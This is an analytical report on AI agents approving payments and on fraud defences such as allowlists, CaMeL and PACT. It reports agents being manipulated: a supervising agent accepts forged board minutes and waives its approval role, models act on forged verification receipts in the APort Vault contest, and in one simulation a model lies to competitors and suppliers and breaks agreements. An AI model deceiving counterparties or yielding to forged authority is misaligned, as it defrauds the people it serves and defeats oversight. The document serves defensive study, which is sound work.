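Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested an AI approver with a broader job than auto mode's classifier. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup, had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, Claudius gave too many discounts and free items. For the second phase, the companies added a supervising agent, Seymour Cash, which told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval.

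Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times that number. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each of these cost the shop the full value of the sale. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started to make money despite its supervisor.

Seymour Cash approved eight requests for every one it refused, a rate of about 89%, slightly below the 93% for Claude Code's human users. The two figures aren't comparable, because most coding commands are harmless, whereas these requests were for the concessions that Seymour Cash was there to limit.

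Anthropic gives two reasons for the leniency. It suspects that training the models to be helpful made them decide like "a friend who just wants to be nice". The two agents also ran on the same model, so the supervisor shared many of the other agent's blind spots. Procedures worked better than supervision. When Anthropic made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before answering a customer, its quotes became more realistic.

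Claudius was also poor at judging who had authority. During a vote on the supervisor's name, an employee said that a whole part of the company had voted for one option. Claudius accepted this without evidence, then confused choosing a name with choosing a chief executive and announced that a member of staff had won the job. The people running the project had to reverse the result.

### The forged board papers

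In November 2025, Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom try the shop. Joanna Stern's account, which To Vima republished, describes nearly 70 journalists negotiating with Claudius in a workplace chat. The first version, which had no supervisor, dropped all its prices to zero after a journalist cited a company rule that didn't exist, and it was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

The second version had a newer model and Seymour Cash to supervise it, and for a while it refused price cuts. Then another journalist gave Claudius a forged document about the company's legal status and forged minutes of a board meeting. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour Cash's power to approve decisions and had temporarily stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour Cash. After they discussed it, Seymour Cash accepted that the board had overruled it, and everything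 in the shop became free again.

The supervisor got its evidence from the agent it was supposed to check. Andon Labs had set up the operation and could have said at once whether the board existed, but Stern doesn't mention either agent asking. The alleged fake lawyers exploited the same weakness in people, since each confirmation led back to whoever had made the request.

The experiment was small, and its results may not apply widely. Only snacks and a few larger purchases were at stake, and the journalists were trying to break the system. The supervised version ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, which Anthropic said had fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals because weeks of instructions and conversation had filled its context, the text a model can take into account at once. A payment agent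 that starts afresh with each invoice would avoid that problem.

Later tests of newer models had mixed results. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports a competition that Andon Labs ran between three models in July 2026. Claude Opus 5 won with a record profit of $11,182, but it lied to competitors and suppliers and broke 11 agreements. This result is very different from giving the stock away, but the competition did not test whether the model would accept forged papers.

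In the closest later test, by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, emails with false evidence of a user's consent eventually worked in almost every scenario. Those emails had gone through many revisions, whereas the journalist forged one set of papers for a single target. GPT-6 Astra's improvement on OpenAI's tests of unauthorised transactions is less relevant, because an agent can stay within its instructions and still be wrong about who issued them.

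### Where each approver is stronger

The table compares a human approver with an AI approver for payments.

| | Person | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes or hours, which leaves time for doubts | Seconds, so mistakes also take effect in seconds |
| Volume | Limited by staff hours | Limited mainly by cost |
| Consistency | Varies with the person and the day | Steadier, but one successful trick may work at many companies |
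| Knowledge outside the file | Knows colleagues, suppliers and recent events | Has wide general knowledge, but knows only what the company supplies about its own business |
| Telephoning someone | Can do so at any time | Needs a tool for it and a trusted number |
| Fatigue | Attention drops with repetition | No drop in Anthropic's study, though a crowded context may have a similar effect |
| Accountability | Can explain a decision and face consequences | Leaves a record, but somebody else answers for the loss |

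Jagtiani and colleagues illustrate AI's advantage in volume with a hypothetical bank that receives 800 fraud alerts a day. Staff spend 15 minutes on each, or 200 hours in total, and about 90% of the alerts turn out to be false. In the example, an AI assistant groups and summarises the alerts so that staff review 400 for nine minutes each, or 60 hours in total. These figures are only assumptions, but staff who must review 800 alerts a day are likely to end up like the testers after their fiftieth prompt.

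Jagtiani and colleagues are more cautious about speed. Older wire frauds typically took two or three days of emails. Some impersonations of executives now lead to a transfer within 10 to 30 minutes of the first contact, so an approver that decides instantly removes what little time someone has to notice the fraud. They argue that AI is most useful for detecting uncertainty early and slowing risky payments. An agent could approve a payment to a familiar account in seconds and hold a payment to a new one until the next day.

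Knowledge from outside the file is harder to replace. In Project Vend, an employee proposed a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to sign until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The law is public and may well have been in the models' training data, but neither agent raised it. In a payments office, the useful knowledge is often more local. A clerk may have spoken to the supplier the day before, or know that the chief executive is on a flight and can't be on a video call. A company could give an agent some of this information, but much of it is never written down.

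A person's ability to telephone someone helps only if they use it. In the alleged scheme, the demand for secrecy made asking a colleague feel like disobedience. Brinsa argues that an employee who holds a payment to check it needs to know that the company will support them, even if the caller turns out to be the real boss. An agent has no job to lose, so it should be easier to make it refuse a chief executive, but Project Vend suggests that training a model to please people can weaken its resistance in much the same way.

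Accountability gives employees a reason to be careful, and a company can learn from a bad decision by asking the employee what happened. An agent's explanation is less dependable, because the model may produce a plausible reason that didn't determine its choice. The company would therefore need to keep the documents the agent read and a record of its tool calls, along with the name of a person responsible for the system.

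### Why a second approver on the same model adds little

One apparent remedy for an unreliable approver is to add another. How much this helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each approver misses a fraction p of fakes. Let X be 1 when the first misses a particular fake and 0 when it doesn't, and let Y be the same for the second. Both X and Y have mean p and variance p(1 − p). If r is the correlation between them, then

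P(both miss) = E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y) = p² + r·p(1 − p).

The two approvers' misses are independent when r is 0, and they miss exactly the same fakes when r is 1. The table uses an illustrative miss rate of p = 0.1.

| Correlation r | Both miss | Chance that the second misses a fake the first has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 77.5% |
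| 1 | 10% | 100% |

A company that assumed independence would expect 10 fakes in 1,000 to get past both approvers. With a correlation of 0.5, the number would be 55. A single approver would let through 100, so the second would still help, but far less than the company believed.

Two copies of one model won't always give the same output, because output depends partly on chance, but they share whatever they learned in training. In Project Vend, Claudius and Seymour Cash both saw nothing wrong with the onion contract and accepted the board papers.

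Using a model from another company helps less than it would if models' errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are correlated across providers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions whose answers were already known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar designs as causes.

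Those figures can't be used directly in the formula, because the study measured each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. When an event surprises everyone, all forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even if they reasoned differently. The models tested are also old. The correlation between current models' misses on fake invoices could be much lower or somewhat higher.

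*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) studies a task closer to approval, because its models judge work against written criteria. It compares ordinary language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when set to reason at length. A decision model from a second vendor made correlated errors on six of seven panels of judgments. Passing cases from one judge to another brought only small gains.

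The study counts disagreement with human raters as an error, but the raters sometimes disagreed with each other, so some of the shared errors may be defensible judgments. They could also come from shared training or a tendency to read the criteria too literally, and the study can't separate these explanations. The cause makes no practical difference to a company choosing a second approver, because buying a more expensive model from the same vendors did not remove the correlation between errors.

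Sharing a file can also produce correlated errors, even between approvers that have nothing else in common. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 fakes contain no clue at all, as the £48,000 invoice doesn't. Every approver who sees only the file misses those 50. Suppose each also misses 50 of the other 950, independently of the other. Each approver's miss rate is then 10%, and the number of fakes that both miss is

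50 + 950 × (50 ÷ 950)² ≈ 52.6.

That is about 5.3% of the fakes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47. The second approver catches nearly all the fakes that the first missed through inattention, but none of the 50 that the file can't reveal. A better model, a model from a different company or a second clerk would also miss those 50.

Jagtiani and colleagues draw a similar lesson from Zillow, an American property company that used several models to value, bid for and resell homes. The models were all trained on data from the same period of rising prices, so when the market slowed in 2021 they all overestimated future prices. The company lost $881 million that year. The paper recommends treating disagreement between models as a signal to slow down and involve a person. This is sensible but works only when at least one model detects a problem. If two approvers each miss 10% of fakes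 and their errors are independent, 18% of fakes will be missed by exactly one of them and revealed by the disagreement. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that share falls to 9%, while the share missed by both rises from 1% to 5.5%.

Agreement is therefore weak evidence that a decision is right. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Decision-Security Problem* proposes testing whether people and AI tools still agree, under attack, on what is happening, who has authority and what action they may take. Claudius and Seymour Cash would have passed a test of agreement on all three after they read the board papers. A useful test would also compare the answers with the facts. The article partly supports this, since it also calls for verifying authority.

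A human who approves payments from an agent's summary may add little protection for the same reason. According to the article, a false summary can mislead a decision-maker who never sees the original source. If the manufacturer's agent reports that the £48,000 invoice matches the order and the delivery, its manager will find the report accurate. The manager would also need to know that the account number is new and came from the invoice, and would then need to ask the supplier about it.

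## Fixed payment rules enforced outside the model

Ordinary software can detect that the account on the £48,000 invoice is new by comparing the account in the payment request with the one in the company's records, without relying on the agent's summary. If the two differ, the software refuses the payment. This deterministic check runs after the model produces a tool call and before any instruction reaches the bank.

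### What the software reads

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes one design, the Open Agent Passport. The passport is a signed file that lists what an agent may do and sets limits, such as $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a day. Whenever the model produces a tool call, the agent's software pauses and sends the call to a separate program, which compares it with the passport. The median check took 53 milliseconds.

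The program takes the recipient, amount and currency from the model's tool call, but it also needs facts that the model can't change. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a rule for bulk discounts, which takes the customer's tier from a signed login token and the order quantity from the model. The model can request any quantity, but the rule accepts only some quantities.

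The amount must also be the one the customer will pay. The payment service in *TrustBound* (2026) reads it from the signed checkout. If the checkout is for $200 but the accompanying data gives $1, the service refuses the payment.

AWS enforces the rules outside both the agent and its tools, because a model can't be relied on to enforce its own limits and because rules scattered across many tools are hard to audit. Its gateway blocks any call unless a rule permits it, whereas Bankr's wallet controls are optional.

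### Recipient, amount, daily total and duplicates

Suppose the agent asks to pay an amount a into account r for supplier s. The software could require all of the following:

recipient: r ∈ A(s)

amount: 0 < a ≤ m

daily total: T + a ≤ B

duplicates: k ∉ K

Here A(s) is the set of accounts on file for that supplier, and m is the largest single payment allowed. T is the total already paid that day and B is the daily budget. The payment's identifier is k, and K is the set of identifiers already used.

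The recipient must exactly match an entry on the approved list, so an account number that only resembles an approved one fails the test. In Mellafe Zuvic's tests, ScopeGate refused attempts that used changed capitals, extra spaces, invisible characters or lookalike letters.

The amount test is easy to get wrong. ScopeGate at first refused only amounts greater than the ceiling, so it let through values that weren't numbers, which never count as greater than anything. The corrected rule accepts only a finite number between zero and the ceiling. *TrustBound* also rejects negative amounts, which would pass under a simple ceiling and could reduce the day's total.

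A daily spending limit requires a record of earlier payments. *APEX* (2026) adds the new amount to the day's spending and blocks the payment if the sum exceeds the budget. But if a company has spent £40,000 of a £50,000 budget and two requests for £8,000 arrive together, the check may add each one separately to the £40,000 and approve both, bringing spending to £56,000. *TrustBound* avoids this by reserving part of the budget for each attempted payment in a single step that no other request can interrupt.

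If payment rules don't keep a running total, an attacker can split a large payment into small ones. Uchibeke acknowledges this weakness in version 1.0 of the Open Agent Passport, which evaluates each call separately even though its example passport contains a daily limit. A draft of version 1.1 adds running totals.

The duplicate test stops the same payment from going out twice, whether through a software retry or an attacker's replay. *APEX* marks a payment token as used after its first success and blocks a second use. ScopeGate confirms only that a trusted identifier is present, so another component has to detect repeats. The identifier shouldn't come from the model, which could create a new one for the same bill.

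The software in *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) counts a payment attempt as used before the tool runs. If the connection then fails, the software refuses a retry, even if no money moved. This prevents double payments, but someone has to sort out any stuck payments.

### What happens after a refusal

In the Open Agent Passport, the program runs its tests in order and stops at the first failure, so the payment tool doesn't run. The program signs a record of the decision and returns a reason code, which the agent can use to tell the user, for example, that the recipient isn't on the list. It also refuses the payment if the passport has expired or the policy is missing.

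The specification has a third outcome, referring the payment to a person, but Uchibeke's software did not yet support it in March 2026. *AESP* (2026), another proposed payment protocol, sends every request that no policy permits to a review system. Review suits supplier payments better than outright refusal, which can leave an honest supplier unpaid. But AESP approves a payment if any one of an agent's policies permits it, so a loose policy written for emergencies can override a strict one written for daily use.

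People also make mistakes when they write rules. In an example from AWS, one rule allows refunds under $100 to gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 to gold and platinum customers. Together they block every refund to a gold customer. Loosening a rule can also have unintended effects. Shivakumar and colleagues describe an agent with two permissions, one to delete file B once and one to delete file A once. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, deleting A uses up that permission and leaves none for B. The agent can also delete A twice.

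AWS offers software that mathematically detects conflicts between rules, and it lets a language model draft the rules from an administrator's description. Mellafe Zuvic's requirement that approved values come from outside the model also covers drafting, so it would rule this out. The risk seems smaller than with a payment agent, because a model drafting rules needn't read invoices, which gives outsiders little opportunity to influence it. The model could still misunderstand the administrator, and checking for conflicts can't prove that a limit of £60,000 should have been £6,000.

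### The APort Vault contest

The largest test of such a check began as a public contest. APort Technologies, which Uchibeke founded, ran a simulated bank from March to August 2026 and invited people to talk its payment agent into making forbidden transfers. The prizes were $500 for Level 3, $1,000 for Level 4 and $5,000 for Level 5. Nobody won the Level 5 prize.

In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed the attacks on other models. After removing empty entries and seven that contained personal information, he had 4,371 attacks from 1,128 sessions. He ran each on 14 models from eight laboratories, with and without the check. Each test had two versions, one using all the attacker's messages and one using only the last. The study completed 225,964 of the 244,776 planned runs, where a run is one attack on one model under one set of conditions.

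Each attack stayed at the level its author chose. For runs without the check, the last column gives the share in which the model requested a payment.

| Level | What the policy allowed | Attacks | Runs with a payment request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to $50,000 to anyone | 709 | 10.9% |
| 2 | Up to $2,500 to three recipients | 938 | 3.0% |
| 3 | Up to $500 to one recipient, with a daily limit | 578 | 0.1% |
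| 4 | Up to $1,000 to one recipient, with a daily limit, a duplicate check and an audit code | 1,293 | 79.4% |
| 5 | No payments | 853 | 25.3% |

The high figure for Level 4 includes payment requests that were not violations. The instructions at that level told the agent to process documented transfers to one approved recipient, and the account history showed earlier payments to it. Only 25 of the 34,972 runs without the check sent money to anyone else. A benchmark that counted every request as a successful attack would mostly have counted cases where the agent followed its instructions.

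Uchibeke therefore separately counts requests, completed payments and unpermitted transfers, which are completed payments to recipients the policy does not allow. The main results come from Levels 2 to 4, where the policy allowed some recipients and forbade others.

| Levels 2 to 4 | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a payment request | 28,543 | 25,527 |
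| Runs with a completed payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs with an unpermitted transfer | 140 | 0 |

The check reached its result of zero while refusing only 187 of the 25,640 transfer calls it evaluated. Of the refused calls, 148 named a forbidden recipient, 17 had an invalid amount, 13 broke a limit and 9 lacked an audit code.

The two columns have different totals because some models lack full results with the check on. In the 68,970 cases where the same attack ran on the same model in both conditions, there were 105 unpermitted transfers without the check and none with it.

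### What a zero can establish

A result of zero doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If each session had a chance q of producing an unpermitted transfer, the chance of seeing none in 790 sessions would be

(1 − q)<sup>790</sup>,

which falls to 5% when q is about 3 ÷ 790, or 0.38%. This is the upper bound that Uchibeke reports. Using all 69,297 runs instead would give a bound of 0.0043%, but that would exaggerate the evidence, because a single attack can account for as many as 26 of the runs with the check on.

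The software either finds a recipient on the list or doesn't, so an attack could succeed only by exploiting a fault in the software or bypassing it. The bound covers faults that attackers like these would have found, but not the chance that a company's list is wrong.

The 140 forbidden transfers made without the check came from only 24 sessions, and one session accounted for 67 of them. Five of the 14 models made none. Uchibeke argues that a company can't just choose one of those five, because success against one set of attacks doesn't guarantee success against the next. This is a good reason to have the check, but he goes too far in concluding that the choice of model didn't determine whether forbidden transfers happened, since it clearly mattered when there was no check.

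His earlier paper reported a larger difference in the live contest, where attackers succeeded in 74.6% of 788 attempts at Level 1 and in none of 879 at Level 5. Those figures are little evidence of the check's value, because the Level 1 policy allowed payments to anyone and the Level 5 policy allowed none. The replay at Level 5 has the same problem. Its instructions also told the model to call the payment tool and said a guard would intercept the call. Models often called the tool again after a refusal, making 9,385 calls in 4,960 runs, and the check refused them all.

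### The forged receipts

Most of the unpermitted transfers came from attacker messages that included a fake result from the bank's own recipient-verification tool. The fake result made the recipient appear to have passed a check that never took place. This happened in 103 attempts from eight sessions, all at Level 2.

Without the payment check, these attempts produced 111 of the 113 unpermitted transfers at Level 2 in runs that replayed the whole conversation, or 7.7% of 1,441 such runs. When the model saw only the last message, 532 runs had one unpermitted transfer.

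Seven models made such transfers: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8 Max, GLM-5.3, two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) and two of DeepSeek V4 (Flash and Pro). The other seven, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, made none. The forged result arrived in the attacker's own message, not from the tool, so a model could have rejected it by checking where it came from.

Uchibeke explains that the forgery leads the model to treat something as already checked when it hasn't been. The model may still apply the rules and find them satisfied. Instructing it to verify every recipient wouldn't necessarily help, because the forgery already looks like that verification.

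With the payment check on, the forged receipts produced no unpermitted transfers in 1,234 whole-conversation runs. The software compared the actual recipient with the list and did not use the conversation. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 have no whole-conversation results with the check on, but the comparison would work the same way for any model's request.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that a fixed rule can make a false claim of verification irrelevant. It is weaker evidence of how often such claims fool models, because so few sessions used them. The rule also stops a forgery only if it names a forbidden recipient. If a forged document had claimed that the bank owed money to an approved recipient, the rule would have allowed the payment.

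### What the contest left out

Uchibeke designed, ran and analysed the test, and his company develops the specification he was testing. He reduces this conflict of interest by releasing most of the data and the scoring code, and by taking the main result from the transfers the software executed rather than from the two AI judges that also read the transcripts. One of those judges missed 35.6% of the outcomes that the transfer records confirmed.

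No real money moved, and the agent had only one kind of transfer tool. At Level 4, the software also required an audit code that the published policy doesn't enforce, so the Level 4 result applies to a slightly stricter check than the one other companies can download.

The check allowed more than 99% of the transfer calls at Levels 2 to 4, but every request in the study came from an attacker, so this rate doesn't show how often the check would refuse honest customers. The payments it allowed were not necessarily proper either, because nobody established whether the reasons given for them were true in the 25,370 runs with completed payments. An attacker could have invented a bill from a permitted recipient and had it paid without breaking a rule.

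This matters less when the attacker has no access to the recipient's account, since the money goes to an approved company that may return it. It matters a great deal if the recipient is dishonest, such as when a real supplier bills for work it never did. A list of permitted recipients can't catch these cases, but fixed rules that match the invoice to an order and a delivery record could catch some of them.

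### The £48,000 invoice, with a clean record and a corrupted one

Suppose the manufacturer limits each payment to £60,000 and each day's total to £200,000, and has already paid £90,000 today. Its software keeps a list of accounts for each supplier. The fraudster's account may be missing from the supplier's list, or the fraudster may have already persuaded someone to replace the supplier's real account with the false one.

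| Rule | False account not on record | False account already on record |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may use the payment tool | Pass | Pass |
| The account is on file for this supplier | Fail | Pass |
| £48,000 is within the £60,000 limit | Not reached | Pass |
| £90,000 + £48,000 is within the £200,000 budget | Not reached | Pass |
| The company hasn't already paid this invoice | Not reached | Pass |
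| Result | Refused | Paid to the fraudster |

If the supplier's record has not been tampered with, the list stops the fraudulent payment even when the agent is completely convinced, but it also blocks payment to a supplier that really has changed banks. As Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue, only further verification can prevent both errors, so the difficult decision becomes whether to change the supplier's record rather than whether to approve the payment.

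If a record is corrupted, every rule works correctly and the fraudster still gets the money. Shivakumar and colleagues warn that a compromised directory can likewise return a wrong address, which their software then accepts. Mellafe Zuvic explicitly excludes a corrupted list from ScopeGate's guarantee. The earlier requirement that a payment agent should not be able to edit supplier records removes one way to corrupt them, but a fraudster can still deceive whoever can edit them.

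In Baltimore, The Banner reports, somebody submitted all the documents needed to change the bank account on file for a regular city contractor. The employees who handled the change broke no city policy. The receiving bank flagged the payment because the account holder's name didn't match the company the city meant to pay. The bank's information about the account was independent of the city's corrupted record.

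Once a false account is on file for a supplier, later payments to that supplier go there too, even when the invoices are genuine. UK Finance counts 2,092 payments from business accounts in the invoice and mandate scams of 2025, or about 1.7 per case, but doesn't say how many followed a change to a supplier record.

Payment limits reduce the damage but seldom prevent it. The payments in those cases averaged about £13,400, well below the manufacturer's limit of £60,000 and probably below the limit of most companies that buy in bulk. A daily budget of B caps the loss from a fraud lasting D days at D × B, which for the manufacturer is £1 million over five working days. A separate budget for each supplier, based on what the company has ordered from it, would be much tighter.

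A more useful rule checks payment history as well as the supplier's record. *AESP* includes a review of first payments among its eight checks. The manufacturer would have to apply this review to account numbers rather than supplier names, because it has paid this supplier many times but never this account. The false change to the record doesn't alter past payments, so the software would still hold the £48,000. Someone would still have to verify the new account before releasing the money.

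## Keeping untrusted text from choosing the payee

Payment rules catch a false account number only after the agent has put it into a payment request. Some designs instead stop the invoice from supplying the account number. They set the agent's steps before it opens any outside document, then record where each value came from.

### Fixing the plan first

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action.

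Their most restrictive pattern lets the model choose from a list of fixed actions without seeing what those actions return. A manager could ask the agent to pay a particular purchase order, and ordinary software would pay the amount and account on file. The model would never read an invoice, so no invoice could mislead it. But the manufacturer bought the agent to read invoices, and somebody else would have to do that instead.

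Another pattern gives each document to a separate model that has no tools and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. In one example, an agent searches a set of files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. At worst, the separate model mistakes a malicious file for an invoice. That limit offers less protection in an approval chain, where a fraudster may only need a fake invoice to be accepted as valid.

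An agent can also list its tool calls in advance and then carry them out in order. Text in an invoice can't add a step to the list, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that it can still change the details of a step. If the plan is to pay the account on the invoice, a fraudster can receive the payment by putting their own account number there.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, show how much protection planning alone gives. They tested their own agent, Randori, on a banking benchmark that pairs each of 16 tasks with nine attacks. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a step that the plan would never contain, so it generally fails without further defence. In the other 47, the plan already includes a step the attacker can use. The £48,000 invoice is the same kind of case as those 47, because the manager did ask for a payment.

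### How CaMeL traces an account number

CaMeL, presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), adds a check on the details. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A planning model sees the user's request and writes a short program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from outside text. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

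The interpreter also labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. The CaMeL paper calls these labels capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, which carry permission to use a resource, they only describe a value.

Suppose the manager asks the agent to pay the supplier's latest invoice. A simplified plan might be:

```
invoice = find_email("latest invoice from the supplier")
amount  = extract(invoice, "amount due")
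account = extract(invoice, "account number")
send_money(to=account, amount=amount)
```

The planning model writes all four lines before anyone opens the email. When the interpreter runs the first three, it stores these values:

| Name | Value | Sources on the label |
|---|---|---|
| invoice | The text of the email | Outside email |
| amount | £48,000 | Outside email, second model |
| account | The fraudster's account number | Outside email, second model |

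Labels carry over when the program combines values. If it computes a new value from u and v, then

sources(new value) = sources(u) ∪ sources(v),

so adding tax to the amount doesn't make the total any more trustworthy.

Before running the fourth line, the interpreter checks it against the company's payment policy. If the policy requires a payee's account to come from the manager or the company's own records, the interpreter refuses the payment because the account is labeled "outside email", even if nobody has detected the fraud.

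If the invoice contained a hidden instruction, the second model might follow it, but could only return a wrong value. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which defines such designs formally enough for a computer to check, likewise concludes that an injection can corrupt the values a fixed plan works with but can't make the agent call another tool.

The refusal leaves the real supplier unpaid. A better plan would replace the third line with one that looks up the supplier's account in the company's records, so that the company supplies both the authority to pay and the account number. The fraudster's number would then never reach the payment tool, and the real supplier would receive the £48,000 it is owed, even though the invoice was forged. An allowlist alone would only have blocked the payment.

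### Which fields the invoice may fill

An agent needs some invoice data to make a payment, so a company can't ban all of it. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* that a defence should check each field of a tool call separately. If a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to the boss, the page should determine the text of the email but not the recipient. A rule that can only allow or block the whole call must either block this request or also allow one in which the page has changed the recipient.

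Their system, PACT, gives each field a role and each role a minimum level of trust. It allows a value v in a field only if

trust(v) ≥ minimum(role of the field).

Accounts and recipients are targets, which outside text may not choose. Message bodies are content, which it may.

Researchers disagree about the amount of a payment. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PROVISO*, use an invoice as their main example and let it supply the amount but not the recipient. Nikolaou and colleagues give a sample rule that refuses a payment if either one comes from an untrusted source. The manufacturer could reasonably choose these settings:

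| Field | May the invoice supply it? | Alternative source | Harm from a false value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee's account | No | Supplier record | The money goes to a thief |
| Amount | Only if there is no order | Purchase order | The supplier gets too much or too little |
| Due date | Yes | Contract | The company pays early or late |
| Invoice number | Yes | None | A duplicate may escape notice |

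An allowed field can still contain false information. If a supplier bills £84,000 for parts worth £48,000, the false amount has the same label as the true one would have had, so a rule based only on origin must accept both or refuse both.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of falsehood by whether the source has authority over the matter. In one case, a buyer asks for a refund of $1,074.99 when the marketplace's order record authorises $899.99. The user has told the agent to take the refund from the order record, so the buyer's figure is an attack on a decision that the buyer has no right to make. If the user had asked only what reason the buyer gave, a false reason would be misinformation from the proper source, and detecting it would usually take independent evidence. The manufacturer can check the £84,000 against its purchase order,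 but it has no such record for an electricity bill, where the amount depends on a meter reading.

A trusted source can also supply the wrong value. In *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) built 50 cases of this kind. In one, the user asks the agent to email a manager, but the agent takes the legal team's address from the company directory. A check that considered only where the value came from let all 50 through.

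Their own system, IntentFlow, compares each value with what the user asked for. It blocked all 50 and allowed 50 legitimate requests, but the researchers had given it a correct record of the user's intentions. It would detect the agent picking another supplier's account, but probably not a false account number on the right supplier's record, because the manager's request names only the supplier and the number comes from the record.

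### The cost in unfinished work

CaMeL's original evaluation used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, office, travel and workplace chat tasks. According to Garby and colleagues, two attacks succeeded. One was arguably scored wrongly, because the agent had only quoted hotel reviews. The other used a file containing instructions on whom to pay, which CaMeL's designers don't consider one of the threats it is meant to stop. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the drop in completed tasks as comparatively modest.

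Tests in 2026 found a much larger drawback. Some also included Progent, which instead sets rules about which tools an agent may use and what details it may pass to them. In *Progent* (2025), a language model drafts these rules for each task and can revise them after seeing a tool's result. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested both systems on 60 open-ended tasks.

The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed when they were not under attack. In the banking row, "no rules" means CaMeL with its policies turned off.

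| Test | No rules | CaMeL | Another design |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Claude Haiku 4.5 (Nikolaou and colleagues) | Not tested | 50.5% | CaMeLoT, 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini (Fan and colleagues) | 59.8% | 30.9% | PACT, 46.4% |
| AgentDojo banking tasks, GPT-5.2 (Garby and colleagues) | 66.7% | 37.5% | Randori, 75.0% |
| Altered details, average of five models (Zhang and colleagues) | 95.3% | 13.3% | Progent, 74.9% |
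| Open-ended tasks, GPT-4o (Li and colleagues) | 53.3% | 0% | Progent, 6.7% |

CaMeL's zero is a poor predictor of how it would handle invoices. Every task in that test requires the agent to change its plan partway through, for instance when it finds at checkout that it has to log in first, and CaMeL can't do that. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need such a change, and paying a regular supplier rarely would.

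The banking result is more relevant. Garby and colleagues also got 37.5% with a second model, and Nikolaou and colleagues' run with a third model works out to the same rate, six of the 16 banking tasks. This suggests that the policies limited the result more than the models did. Some of the tasks require the agent to read a file and pay whoever it names, which the policies forbid. The manufacturer could avoid many of these refusals because it has a supplier record to consult.

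Better models should complete some of the tasks that now fail under these systems. In Nikolaou and colleagues' test, 22 of the 97 tasks failed under both CaMeL and CaMeLoT because the planning model wrote a plan that didn't accomplish the task. Both systems blocked another 17 on policy grounds, and a better model would help with those only if it found a plan the policy allows.

In Zhang and colleagues' test, CaMeL cut successful attacks from 17.0% to 1.3%, but the agent finished only 13.3% of its tasks, so it had few chances to do harm. PACT stopped all 27 attacks on GPT-4o-mini, though the model resisted 24 of them without any defense. With only 27 attacks, PACT's true failure rate could still be as high as about 10.5%.

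In Zhang and colleagues' test, Progent prevented agents from completing about a fifth of the tasks and provided almost no protection, since 15.4% of attacks still succeeded. The attacks changed a detail in a tool call that the task required anyway. In a closer analysis of two models, Progent blocked only eight of 116 harmful calls. A request to pay an invoice doesn't contain the account number, so a rule drafted from that request can't check whether the number is correct. Ma and colleagues likewise found defences less effective when such details came from a file instead of the request.

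Revising the rules after the agent has read the invoice could fill the gap, but the invoice would then influence the same rules meant to guard against it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that an attacker would have to defeat two separate prompts to change Progent's rules this way. The defence still depends on a language model ignoring malicious text.

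Permission rules work better when someone knows the legitimate destinations in advance. Ameur and colleagues built a simplified version of Progent with a fixed list of permitted domains. It blocked 19 of 20 attacks and allowed all 20 ordinary tasks.

### Letting some outside values through

Randori completed more banking tasks than CaMeL partly because its planning model can endorse an outside value, or mark it as acceptable for a sensitive action. The model must do this before it sees any outside text, so the text of an invoice can't influence which values it endorses. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, the share of tasks completed fell from 75.0% to 62.5% on one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% on another. Each percentage is uncertain by about 20 points either way because there were only 16 tasks.

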